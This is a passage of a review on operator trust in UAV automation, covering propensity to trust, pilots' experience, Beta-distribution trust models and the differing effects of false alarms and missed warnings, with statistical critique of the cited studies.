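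However, the bank survey reveals a problem with the simple version of the claim. Employees with a higher propensity to trust automation also thought that ChatGPT performed better, with a coefficient of 0.56. Propensity was linked to trust both directly and through opinions of the system's performance, process and purpose. Multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results gives a total of about 0.57, compared with 0.34 for the direct link alone.

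After the launch, the university study estimated the effect of propensity while holding constant the staff's own ratings of usability, reliability and other qualities. If trusting people found the software easier to use because they were trusting, the model would have attributed that effect to usability. Propensity could therefore have kept some indirect influence even if its direct influence disappeared. People who give high ratings on one question about technology may also just give high ratings on the next. Separating these explanations would require showing people with different propensities the same system performance and comparing their ratings with what the system did.

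There are other reasons to doubt that propensity permanently stops mattering. Baer, Matta and colleagues (2018) dispute a similar consensus about coworkers, that propensity hardly matters once people know each other. They point out that people regularly vary around their usual tendencies, and that the causes can lie outside the relationship. Learned trust may also fade. In driving-simulator experiments reported in *Understanding trust calibration in automated driving* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues), trust rose over short-term use but had dropped after four months. An operator who returns to a UAV after a long break may not trust it as much as before, though whether propensity then regains its influence is a guess.

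Propensity to trust automation probably loses influence over an operator's trust in the UAV functions they can watch and check. There is much less reason to expect this for functions the operator has never seen in use.

### The perfect automation schema

A generally trusting operator might also lose trust faster than a sceptic when the automation fails. Researchers explain this with the "perfect automation schema", a set of beliefs that combines high initial expectations of automation with low forgiveness after it fails (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023, *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*).

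One false airspeed reading contradicts the belief of an operator who thinks a modern autopilot never makes this error, but doesn't surprise an operator who expects it now and then. If the first operator also thinks that a machine either works or doesn't, their trust may lose what Lee and See call specificity, so that they stop trusting the navigation and the lost-link procedure as well, although neither has failed.

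The two halves of the schema, high expectations and all-or-none thinking about automation, do not necessarily go together. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) wrote a questionnaire with a separate scale for each and had people work with imperfect automated aids. The two scales were only weakly related. All-or-none thinking was associated with a larger fall in trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations were not. This suggests that a trusting operator who accepts that machines sometimes fail is not especially likely to lose trust in one after an error.

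*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) gives more support to the idea that expectations matter. In its baggage-screening experiment, 225 people searched 200 X-ray images for weapons with an aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy changed their trust more when the aid's reliability rose or fell. This difference disappeared when the researchers influenced what people thought had caused the errors. An operator who knows that ice blocked the pitot tube has a reason to distrust the airspeed reading in icing conditions, but less reason to distrust the autopilot in other conditions.

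The disagreement may come partly from the questionnaires. Gibson and colleagues note that answers within the 2015 questionnaire were not very consistent with one another, and they wrote a new one with acceptable consistency. It predicted perceived trustworthiness, intentions to rely on a system and willingness to endorse its use about as well as the old one. None of those outcomes is a fall in trust after a failure, so the new questionnaire has not yet been shown to identify unforgiving operators.

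A rapid loss of trust can be appropriate. The people in the baggage experiment who reacted more strongly were responding to real changes in the aid. If a UAV's airspeed sensor has failed, an operator should quickly stop trusting whatever depends on it, and a forgiving operator could wait too long.

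## Crewed flying experience and judgements of uncrewed aircraft

Some UAV operators have years of experience flying crewed aircraft, and others have none, but both may have to judge a failed airspeed sensor from the same information on a screen. Former pilots know how an aircraft behaves near a stall, but they also bring habits and standards from crewed aircraft. In a small survey published in 2026, operators with more crewed experience gave UAVs lower ratings, although they seemed no warier of automation in general.

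### The survey of 38 operators

*Exploring the relationship between operator experience, propensity to trust automation* (Grindley, Cherrett and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 38 UAV operators. The operators answered questions about themselves, completed the PTT-A questionnaire on propensity to trust automation, and rated UAV systems on the System Trustworthiness Scale. The researchers compared operators who had flown fewer than 100 crewed hours with those who had flown 100 or more.

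The researchers found no difference between the two groups in propensity to trust automation, but the operators with at least 100 crewed hours rated UAV systems significantly lower for trustworthiness. In a regression analysis, the competence, benevolence and integrity facets of propensity predicted the trustworthiness ratings. Presumably, operators who thought well of machines in general also thought well of UAVs.

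A simple model shows how these findings fit together:

S = a + bP + cE + e

Here S is an operator's rating of UAVs and P is their propensity to trust automation. E is 1 for an operator with at least 100 crewed hours and 0 for anyone else, a is a constant, and e is random error. The average gap in ratings between the two groups is then

b(P₁ − P₀) + c

where P₁ and P₀ are the average propensities of the more and less experienced groups. If those averages are equal, the first part is zero and the whole gap is c. A former pilot and a non-pilot with the same general view of machines would still disagree about UAVs. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, the pilots' lower ratings would then come from learned or situational trust rather than from disposition.

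People can trust automation in one setting and doubt it in another. Pak et al. credit Inagaki (2006) with first raising this possibility. He argued that designers should fit automation to each mode of transport, because pilots and drivers have different training and drivers usually have less time to react. A pilot who moves from an airliner to a UAV stays in aviation, but their training, the information they receive and the time they have to respond may change.

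### How much 38 people can show

Finding "no difference" in a sample this small rules out only a large difference. If the operators were split evenly into two groups of 19, the most favourable case, a t-test, the standard test for comparing two averages, would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in propensity only if the true difference was about 0.93 standard deviations. If the true difference was half a standard deviation, conventionally called medium, the test would miss it about two times in three. Even if the two sample averages were identical, the 95% confidence interval for the true difference would run from about −0.66 to 0.66 standard deviations. With an uneven split of 28 and 10, the true difference would have to be about 1.06 standard deviations for the same 80% chance of detection.

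The small sample also probably makes the gap in trustworthiness ratings look larger than it is. With two groups of 19, a gap is significant only if it is at least 0.66 standard deviations in the sample. If the true gap was 0.4 standard deviations, every sample that reached significance would overstate it by more than 60%. Anyone repeating the survey should therefore expect a smaller gap.

To conclude that crewed experience affects what operators think of UAVs but not what they think of automation, we would need to compare the gap between experienced and other operators on the UAV ratings with the gap on propensity to trust automation. Suppose the experienced operators had scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on the UAV ratings and 0.5 lower on propensity. The UAV gap would be significant (p = 0.04) and the propensity gap would not (p = 0.13), although the two are nearly the same size and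 could easily differ by chance. The experienced operators might then be warier of automation in general, with the survey too small to detect it. If propensity and the UAV ratings had a correlation of 0.5, that undetected difference in propensity would account for 0.25 of the 0.7.

The dividing line at 100 hours also hides large differences in experience. It puts an airline captain with 10,000 hours in the same group as someone with 120, and someone with 90 hours in the same group as someone with none. If ratings fall steadily with experience, dividing people at the middle discards more than a third of the information. The 38 operators would then provide about as much information as 24 whose exact hours were analysed. Exact hours could also help show whether opinions of UAVs drop after the first few months of flying or only after a long career, which would help explain the drop.

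Finally, former pilots may simply give stricter ratings. Checking this would require far more than 38 people, as explained in the earlier discussion of measurement equivalence.

### Two questionnaires with similar ideas

The link between propensity and the UAV ratings is hard to interpret because the two questionnaires ask about similar things. The facets of propensity resemble an influential model of trust between people by Mayer and colleagues, which *The future of mobility-as-a-service* describes as including benevolence (the other party wants to do good) and integrity (the other party consistently keeps to principles the trusting person finds acceptable). Two of the three headings on the System Trustworthiness Scale, process and purpose, are similar to these. Niichel (2019), in *Exploring the Effects of Experience on Drone Piloting*, explains process as keeping to principles the pilot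 finds acceptable, and purpose partly as benevolence. The table lists the facets beside their nearest counterparts.

| Facet of propensity | Nearest part of the System Trustworthiness Scale | Shared idea |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Performance | It can do the job |
| Benevolence | Purpose | It serves the user's interests |
| Integrity | Process | It works by acceptable principles |
| Trusting stance | None | – |

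Grindley and colleagues report three facets as predictors, and these are the same three that have a counterpart. Trusting stance, the readiness to accept risk, has no counterpart and is not among the reported predictors. This pattern would be expected if part of the link came from asking people similar questions twice, but also if beliefs about machines in general carry over to UAVs, as the theory holds. The survey cannot separate the two explanations.

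The operators completed both questionnaires in one survey, so answering habits, such as a tendency to give high marks, could strengthen the link between propensity to trust automation and opinions of UAVs. If that tendency accounted for a third of the variation in each score, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.33 even if propensity had no effect on opinions. With 38 people, a correlation of 0.32 is enough for statistical significance.

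Designers also shouldn't read much into the particular facets, because Scholz, Kraus and Miller found them closely correlated. If a researcher tests such similar scores one at a time, either all of them or none of them will tend to predict an outcome. Putting all four into one regression nearly doubles the uncertainty about each one's separate effect. With 38 people, the estimates are then about as precise as estimates from 11 people would be if the facets were unrelated. It would be unwise to conclude, for example, that making a UAV seem more benevolent would raise operators' trust in it.

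Researchers could get a cleaner result by measuring propensity to trust automation some weeks before asking about the aircraft. They could also replace some general ratings with predictions, such as how often a particular autopilot would recover from a blocked pitot tube.

### Pilots and automation in general

An older experiment seems to point the other way. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to help people trust machines appropriately, summarises work by Riley with 30 students and 34 professional pilots. Participants classified characters while also attending to a second task. They could use or ignore an automated aid whose reliability varied. The pilots tended to use more automation than the students did, but the two groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. Israelsen attributes the pilots' preference to their trust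 in automated systems they had used before.

The two findings are compatible. Riley compared students with pilots who had extensive experience of automated systems, whereas everyone in the 2026 survey already operated UAVs. Crewed flying may make people readier to use automation than the average student, but no readier than other UAV operators. Riley also recorded use, and people may use an aid they don't rate highly if they have too much else to do. Most importantly, pilots have little reason to compare an aid that classifies characters with an airliner. They could be happy to hand over work to a machine and still expect more of one that flies.

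Riley also found that use of automation depended heavily on the individual. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review likewise lists large individual differences as one reason why automation use is hard to predict. Flying background would be a poor guide to any one operator even if the gap in the 2026 survey is real. If the experienced group's average rating is 0.66 standard deviations lower and ratings follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen experienced operator would still rate UAVs higher than a randomly chosen less experienced one about 32% of the time.

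Airline pilots also seem to become more comfortable with automation as they gain experience of it. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, asked pilots who flew the Boeing 757 and 767 for a large US airline to respond to 16 statements about the aircraft's automatic flight systems, and those with more experience of automation felt more comfortable with it. The answers closely resembled those Earl Wiener had collected at another airline about a decade earlier, so one company's culture probably does not explain the overall pattern of attitudes.

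The pilots in that study had experience with automation, often with the systems they were judging. A pilot who flies a 767 learns how its autopilot behaves, but gets no direct evidence about the autopilot of a ScanEagle. Crewed flying may therefore build pilots' trust in the aircraft they know while setting a standard that a different aircraft fails to meet.

A little evidence also suggests that pilots do not object to uncrewed aircraft flying themselves. AVweb's *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy* describes a survey of 52 pilots at a flying school in Michigan, who imagined flying a small Cessna in clear weather with medium or large UAVs in the area. The UAVs were piloted from the ground in one scenario and fully autonomous in the other. The pilots' willingness to fly did not differ significantly between the two. They averaged about 168 flight hours, enough to put a pilot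 in the more experienced group of the 2026 survey. However, the scenarios kept the UAVs apart from crewed aircraft, so the pilots had little to fear from either kind, and none of them was responsible for what a UAV did.

### Experience with UAVs

Experience flying UAVs differs from experience flying crewed aircraft. Niichel set out to compare civilian operators of small UAVs with different amounts of experience flying them, using an online survey and paying participants $0.25. Of the 187 people in the analysis, 71 had never flown a small UAV and another 71 had flown one once or twice. Only 41 flew often for recreation, and four flew often professionally.

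Participants imagined that a utility company had hired them to find a damaged power line within a square mile. They would be paid only if they found it and returned the aircraft intact, with a bonus for finishing within 30 minutes. They chose between a UAV with propeller guards and a top speed of 25 mph, and an unguarded one with a top speed of 30 mph. They then rated their trust in "the drone" on the twelve-item checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury.

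Average trust did not differ significantly between the four levels of experience (F(3,183) = 0.67, p = 0.57), and experience explained about 1% of the variation in trust. Experience was also not significantly related to which aircraft people chose. Overall, 132 people chose the aircraft with guards.

This is weak evidence about trained operators. Niichel calculated that each group needed about 45 people, but the professional group had four. Half the participants finished in under six minutes, although the survey software had predicted about ten. Participants did not judge automation that could take over a task, because the UAVs in the scenario had none. They also rated the trustworthiness of an aircraft after choosing it themselves, which may have reduced the differences between their ratings.

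The checklist could also have hidden a real effect, because experienced people would rate its statement about familiarity higher. If they trusted the aircraft slightly less in other respects, that higher rating could have cancelled some or all of the difference in their average score.

The survey therefore doesn't contradict the finding about crewed experience. People can have a lot of experience with crewed aircraft and little with UAVs, or the reverse. Researchers need to record both kinds of experience, because former pilots might rate UAVs lower at first but come to agree with their colleagues as they gain experience with the same UAV.

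### Why experienced pilots might rate UAVs lower

Grindley and colleagues recommend tailoring the design of UAV systems and processes to operators with different experience. How to do this depends on why the experienced group gave lower ratings. If former pilots miss the sound of the engine, better information at the control station might help. If they know about faults that others overlook, teaching the others about those faults would make more sense.

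Former pilots may rate uncrewed aircraft differently because they miss the physical cues of a cockpit. Grindley and colleagues noted the absence of these cues in their earlier interview study. Someone who has felt the first shudder of a stall through the seat may see the lack of that cue as a weakness of the whole UAV system, while an operator who has never had it may not think about it. If this is the cause, the gap between the two groups should be largest on questions about how the system works and what it is doing, and should shrink when the control station reproduces some of the missing cues. An experiment could give both groups the same simulated flight with and without engine sound and compare their ratings.

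Pilots may also compare UAVs with certified aircraft. An airliner has backups for its critical systems, which some UAVs lack, and regulators must approve its design before it carries passengers. A pilot could hold the same general view of automation as anyone else but rate a UAV lower because it falls short of that standard. This would fit the airline pilots' comfort with their own automation and the pilots' readiness to use the aid in Riley's experiment. It would also fit *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, which drew on interviews with six UAV operators and emphasised past experience and operators' expectations.

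If the comparison explanation is right, former airline pilots, who are used to dependable automation with several backups, should rate UAVs lower than people who flew the same number of hours in simple light aircraft. If missing physical cues are the main cause, the light-aircraft pilots should rate UAVs at least as low, because they relied on those cues too. Researchers could check this, but not by dividing everyone at 100 hours, which puts both kinds of pilot in one group.

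Confidence in one's own flying explains the ratings less well. According to Niichel's summary of experiments by Lee and Moray (1994), people gave fewer tasks to automation as they became more confident in doing the tasks themselves. But this finding concerns what people choose to do, and a pilot might think an autopilot excellent and still prefer to fly by hand. Confidence would lower the trustworthiness rating only if pilots rated the autopilot relative to their own flying. Skill with a control stick is also of little use on a UAV without manual controls. Confidence could still affect whether a former pilot intervenes, which the survey did not measure.

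The gap might arise entirely because operators with and without crewed experience fly different UAVs, some of which deserve lower ratings than others. As an invented example, suppose everyone who flies a certain small UAV rates it 6 out of 7, and everyone who flies a certain large one rates it 5. If 4 of 19 operators with few crewed hours fly the large UAV, and 14 of 19 with many hours do, the group averages are 5.8 and 5.3. The experienced group's average is half a point lower even though crewed experience has no effect on anyone's opinion.

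Operators seem to base their trust on features of the particular system. In *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces*, Navickienė (2026) interviewed six people who had operated UAVs in the Lithuanian Armed Forces and had trained on different systems. They mentioned the manufacturer, the stability of the control and video signals, the range, and whether the aircraft had a built-in procedure for a lost link. Some lost trust when equipment did not perform as the manufacturer had promised. The interviewees also wanted to work with the same system for a long time to learn its quirks. To rule out differences between aircraft, researchers would have to ask all the operators to rate the same UAV, or compare only those who fly the same type.

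Age and military service could also distort the comparison. It takes time to accumulate 100 crewed hours, so the experienced operators may be older, and many may have learned to fly in the armed forces. The Lithuanian operators disagreed about age. Some thought younger people were better with new technology, one thought older people were more responsible, and others saw no connection between age and trust. Navickienė concludes that trust has more to do with experience, technical literacy and individual characteristics than with age alone, but the effect of age cannot be measured from six people's opinions.

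If older operators were warier of machines in general, their propensity scores should also be lower. Grindley and colleagues found no difference in propensity between the experience groups, which counts slightly against age as the explanation, although their survey could have missed a medium-sized difference. Military service is harder to rule out because it could affect opinions of UAVs without affecting opinions of other automation. For example, a soldier who has lost aircraft to electronic interference might distrust UAVs but still trust office software.

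The remaining explanation is that pilots know more about what can go wrong. Someone who learned to cross-check instruments in a cockpit may be more aware of the trouble that a blocked pitot tube can cause. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* provides some support for this idea, describing research in which experienced fighter pilots could tell reliable UAVs from unreliable ones. Riley's experiment offers less support, since pilots responded to changes in reliability much as students did. However, the task was to classify characters, and knowledge of aircraft would not have helped with that.

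Operators who understand the faults should distinguish better between aircraft. They should rate a UAV with two independent airspeed sensors well above an otherwise identical one with a single sensor, while operators without that knowledge might rate the two about the same. The knowledgeable operators' trust would then have the resolution that Lee and See want. Researchers could test this by measuring the weaknesses of several UAVs and then asking both groups to rate them. If former pilots rated all the UAVs equally low, knowledge of faults would be a poor explanation for their ratings.

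### Whether the lower ratings are more accurate

The survey compared the two groups' ratings with each other, not with the UAVs' actual performance, so it cannot show which group's trust was better calibrated. Suppose experienced operators expect an autopilot to cope with 75 of 100 sensor failures, and less experienced operators expect 90. If it copes with 70, the experienced group is wrong by 5 and the other group by 20. If it copes with 95, those errors are reversed.

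The trustworthiness ratings cannot show whether a group trusts a UAV too much or too little, even when the UAV's record is known, because no score on the scale is the correct one for an autopilot that copes with 70 failures in 100. Researchers would have to ask participants to estimate specific outcomes and compare those estimates with test results. They should do this separately for routine navigation, lost links and sensor failures, since a group could be too trusting about one and too suspicious about another.

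The higher loss rate of some military UAVs makes some caution reasonable, but does not justify a low opinion of every function on every aircraft. If a designer assumed that the experienced operators were wrong and tried to raise their trust, those operators could miss real faults. If the experienced operators' ratings are more accurate, the less experienced operators are the ones who need help.

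## How trust changes with successes, false alarms and missed warnings

Two operators who start with different opinions of a UAV may come to agree after watching it work. How soon they agree depends on how strongly each success and failure affects their trust. The kind of failure also matters, because operators respond differently to false alarms and missed warnings.

### Counting successes and failures

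Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat an operator's trust at any moment as a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). They predict trust from the average of the curve, which depends on two running totals:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success of the automation adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. The starting values of a and b represent the operator's existing opinion of the aircraft. Their ratio sets the initial trust, and the larger their sum, the more evidence it takes to change that trust.

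In an invented example, each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b. A trusting operator starts with a = 18 and b = 2, and a sceptical one starts with a = 6 and b = 4. Both watch the same autopilot, which gets 95% of its decisions right.

| Decisions seen | Successes | Failures | Trusting operator | Sceptical operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 37/42 = 0.88 | 25/32 = 0.78 |
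| 200 | 190 | 10 | 208/240 = 0.87 | 196/230 = 0.85 |

As the totals grow, the starting values matter less and less. If r is the automation's reliability, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of a success and a failure, trust approaches

r·w₁ / (r·w₁ + (1 − r)·w₂)

With r = 0.95, this is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.15), or about 0.86, for both operators. The model is therefore consistent with the theory that propensity to trust automation matters most at the start.

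If the trust value is the share of decisions the operator expects the automation to get right, both operators end up trusting the autopilot too little, since they expect 86% and it achieves 95%. With equal weights they would have reached 0.95. The same three-to-one weighting makes the shortfall much bigger when the automation is poor (trust of 0.44 at 70% reliability) and very small when it is excellent (0.97 at 99%). However, trust may not be that kind of estimate. In the experiment Guo and Yang used to test the model, participants rated the automation's reliability and their trust in it separately.

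A failure can lower trust far more than a success raises it, even if the operator weights them equally, because someone who already expects success learns little from another one. With both weights at 1, the trusting operator's first success would raise trust from 0.900 to 0.905, while a failure would lower it to 0.857, a change nine times as large. A sharp fall in trust after a failure therefore does not by itself show that an operator has overreacted.

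Each failure also lowers trust less as experience accumulates. With the three-to-one weights, a failure on the first decision would take the trusting operator from 0.90 to 0.78. After 200 decisions, one more failure would lower trust by about 0.01.

### How well the model fits people

Guo and Yang tested the model on the ratings of 39 people in a study whose participants averaged 24 years old. The participants steered four simulated UAVs with a joystick and looked for threats in the camera images. An automated detector, which was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, alerted them to possible threats. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

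The researchers predicted each person's trust by fitting the model to that person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth rating after that, using data from the other 38 people as a guide to likely values. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.085 when the model received a new rating only every 25 trials, so its accuracy depended partly on how often people rated their trust.

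An older model by Lee and Moray had a typical error of 0.101 on the same data. Lee and Moray developed it with people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023). The model calculates trust from the previous trial's trust and from the system's performance and any faults in the current and previous trials. A fault has the same immediate effect in trial 60 as in trial 1. Guo and Yang think their own model did better partly because, in it, failures have less effect on trust over time, as was the case for most of their participants.

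Participants' fitted weights were generally larger for failures than for successes. But some people's trust swung widely throughout the session, and four almost always reported very low trust, whatever the detector did. For those four, early differences did not fade over 100 trials. Guo and Yang suggest that propensity to trust automation might explain such differences, but did not test this.

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) also found that people differ in how their trust responds to good and bad performance. It fitted a separate model to each of 51 participants and classed 59.2% as "ambivalent", meaning they responded about equally to both. Another 32.6% were "pessimistic", responding more strongly to failures, and 8.2% were "optimistic". A designer who assumed that every operator reacts more strongly to failures would be wrong about most of these participants.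 The pessimists may include people with the all-or-none beliefs of the perfect automation schema, but the classification describes how trust changed rather than what people believed.

### What the model leaves out

The Beta model assumes that the automation's reliability never changes. Suppose a faulty software update reduces the reliability of the autopilot in the example to 70% after 200 decisions. After 20 more decisions, with 14 successes and 6 failures, the trusting operator's trust falls only from 0.87 to 0.82, because the long record of good performance outweighs the recent failures, even though the operator should now pay attention mainly to those failures.

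The model also needs every task to end in a clear success or failure that the operator sees immediately. Uneventful flying produces no such result for the fallback mode. The model would therefore need separate totals for each function, and those for the fallback mode might stay at their starting values for years.

The model gives every failure the same weight, whether the autopilot turns slightly late or stalls the aircraft, but people do not seem to judge failures equally. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that operators lose more trust when automation fails at an easy task than when it fails at a hard one. An operator who can see at a glance that an airspeed reading is wrong may trust an autopilot much less if it acts on that reading.

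Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also criticise Lee and Moray's model for omitting influences such as workload and risk, and the same criticism applies to the Beta model. Neither model includes the operator's confidence in their own skill. Guo and Yang's participants completed their trials in about an hour, so the data provide no evidence of how trust changes over months of operation.

### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

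The model also treats a false alarm and a missed warning as equivalent, although they give an operator different information. False alarms are a reason to doubt the warning system when it sounds, so they should mainly reduce compliance. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because they are a reason to doubt the system when it is silent.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment in which participants had to report when a gauge went out of range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some participants had an aid that gave many false alarms, and others had one that missed most of these failures.

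| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trials the aid got right | 48 of 80 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Alerts that were correct | 40 of 72 (56%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Silences that were correct | 8 of 8 (100%) | 40 of 72 (56%) |

The two aids have the same overall reliability, but a sensible operator would use them differently. With the first, the operator should check the gauge only after an alert. With the second, the operator should act on every alert at once but keep checking the gauge when there is no alert.

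*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier experiment that used eye tracking to see where people looked. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated UAV to targets, described what they saw there, searched for other small targets on the way and watched a set of gauges for failures. One group had no warning aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. One of these two aids made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm.

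| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before the first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The pilots whose aid tended to miss failures looked at the gauges more than those with no aid, but complied quickly when an alert sounded. Their extra checking took time away from the camera image. They found 61% of the small targets, compared with 82% in the group with the perfect aid, although the differences in detection between groups were not statistically significant.

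Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms took about 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. Wickens and colleagues infer from the response times that the pilots then spent several more seconds checking whether the alert was true. If the aid had been warning of an approaching stall, they could have lost the aircraft because of that delay. But at low workload, every group detected every failure, and all the groups with an aid responded faster than the group without one. Operators can apparently cope with an unreliable warning when they have time, even if it would cause trouble when they are busy.

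The researchers told the student pilots beforehand whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it would tend to make. Because so few errors occurred during the experiment, this briefing may have influenced the pilots' behaviour as much as the errors did.

Dixon and Wickens found a similar pattern in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006), which reports two UAV simulations with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. Participants using unreliable aids handled system failures worse when the aids gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when the aids failed to warn them. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

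Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this independence with more errors and a more sensitive measure. Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target under control while monitoring the gauge. When the aids were silent, participants steered worse with the aid prone to false alarms than with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept checking the gauge, even though that aid never missed a failure. An effect on compliance alone would not have changed steering during silence, so the false alarms had reduced reliance as well.

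Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid also distinguished failures from normal readings less accurately than people with no aid. They scored 2.04 on the standard measure (d′, where higher is better), compared with 3.03 for the unaided group. Participants with the miss-prone aid scored 2.61, which was not significantly worse than having no aid. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with 93% of its correct alerts and 35% of its false ones, so they were not simply ignoring it.

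The results suggest that a designer who sets alert thresholds to allow many false alarms in order to avoid a few misses may lose more than expected. But the gauge was deliberately hard to read, and a false alarm should do less damage when an operator can check the reading in a second.

### False alarms and misses that people notice equally

False alarms and misses may have different effects partly because a false alarm is hard to overlook, while an operator may never notice a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated UAVs using a collision-avoidance aid that was prone to either false alarms or misses.

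Trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to false alarms or to misses, but compliance was lower with false alarms and reliance was lower with misses. Two operators could therefore give a warning system the same trust rating, yet one might be slow to respond to its alerts and the other might keep checking when it was silent. To predict how each would behave, a researcher would need to know which errors that operator had seen.

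*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, Yamani's slides on the same experiment, compares an aid that was always right with aids that were 70% reliable. Trust grew during the session only with the perfect aid. In a statistical analysis, changes in trust accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance. One possible reason is that people who have seen misses check the raw information because they know the aid's silence is uninformative, whether or not they distrust the aid. The researchers did not manipulate trust separately from the errors, so the analysis does not establish that trust caused the change in compliance.

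### More failures and wider failures

Besides giving warnings, automation can perform tasks that an operator may have to take over if it fails. *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance* (2025) tested how trust changes when such failures become more frequent or affect more tasks. The study recruited 20 students at Beijing Jiaotong University and analyzed data from 19. The experiment used the MATB to represent UAV supervision, so no participant flew a UAV.

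Participants always kept the cursor on its target by hand, while automation normally controlled the gauges, radios and fuel. Trials lasted six minutes. In all but one, the automation failed for one, two or three 60-second periods, affecting the gauges alone, the gauges and radios, or all three tasks. Each participant completed all nine combinations and the trial without failures in random order, and filled in the trust checklist by Jian, Bisantz and Drury after each trial.

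Both the number of failures and the number of tasks affected had significant effects on trust, and the number of tasks had the larger effect (0.51 against 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1). One period of failure lowered trust, and a second or third made no significant further difference. Losing automation for the gauges alone had no significant effect. Losing it for the radios as well lowered trust, but also losing it for the fuel system did not lower trust significantly further.

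The researchers call this a plateau. In the Beta model, each further failure would lower trust, but by less each time. With 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small further fall, so it doesn't rule out the model. It does raise the question of what to count as one failure, because an operator who loses the gauges, radios and fuel system together may treat this as three failures or as one.

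The researchers also concluded that failures lowered trust, which made the work feel harder. They suggest that designers could reduce workload by increasing trust. The evidence that lower trust increased workload is weak, because participants rated both after each trial. Workload would have risen anyway when the automation handed tasks back to them, and a hard trial might then have lowered their opinion of the automation. Persuading operators to trust automation while it is failing would also be dangerous, even if it made them feel less busy.

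### Qualified operators and a weak effect

Most of these experiments used students, who may react differently from people who fly UAVs for a living. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified US Army operators of Gray Eagle or Shadow UAVs. They averaged about six years' experience and 878 flight hours. In a 60-minute simulated mission, they controlled a Gray Eagle's camera while an automated aid reported the positions of possible enemy vehicles. The aid was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the rest, and its errors were false alarms.

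The groups did not differ significantly on two established trust questionnaires, including the twelve-item checklist (p = 0.77 and 0.82). But operators with the better aid agreed more that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. These results come from one-sided tests on two individual questions, so they are weaker evidence than a difference on a full questionnaire would be.

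Wilson and colleagues had planned to recruit 34 people, enough to detect a difference of one standard deviation, but the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted recruitment. With 11 people in each group, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. The aid's accuracy could therefore have had a fairly large effect on trust without producing a significant result.

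The task may also have weakened the effect. The researchers asked operators to verify every reported vehicle with the camera, so the operators had little need to decide how far to trust the aid. A false alarm took some of their time but did not leave them exposed to the aid's mistakes.

The operators took part in the evening, mostly after more than 12 hours on duty. Trust in the two aids differed most among the most tired operators, by 5.02 points, compared with 0.41 among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired operators become more sensitive to an aid's accuracy because monitoring a poor one is extra work. But splitting 22 people across two aids and three levels of fatigue leaves an average of fewer than four per group, so one or two unusual operators could have produced this result.

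### Learning from rare errors

Operators of real aircraft see far fewer errors than the participants in these experiments. Yamani calls the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments unrealistically high. In the study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, participants with an unreliable aid encountered 32 errors in 40 minutes. The MQ-9's loss rate in 2015 was 4.0 per 100,000 hours. Even if there had been a thousand lesser faults for every aircraft lost, a fault would have occurred only about once every 25 hours.

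An operator can learn little from a few successes about how reliable automation is when it rarely fails. An autopilot that fails on one flight in 100 has a 37% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. If it does, an operator who watched those flights could not distinguish it from an autopilot that fails on one flight in 1,000.

*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how people's estimates depend on how much they see of a system and how noticeable its errors are. It considers whether the estimates are well calibrated and whether they are sensitive, meaning that they change when the reliability changes. Someone who thinks a 95% reliable aid is right 80% of the time, and a 75% reliable one 60% of the time, is sensitive but poorly calibrated. That person could choose the better aid and still intervene too often with both.

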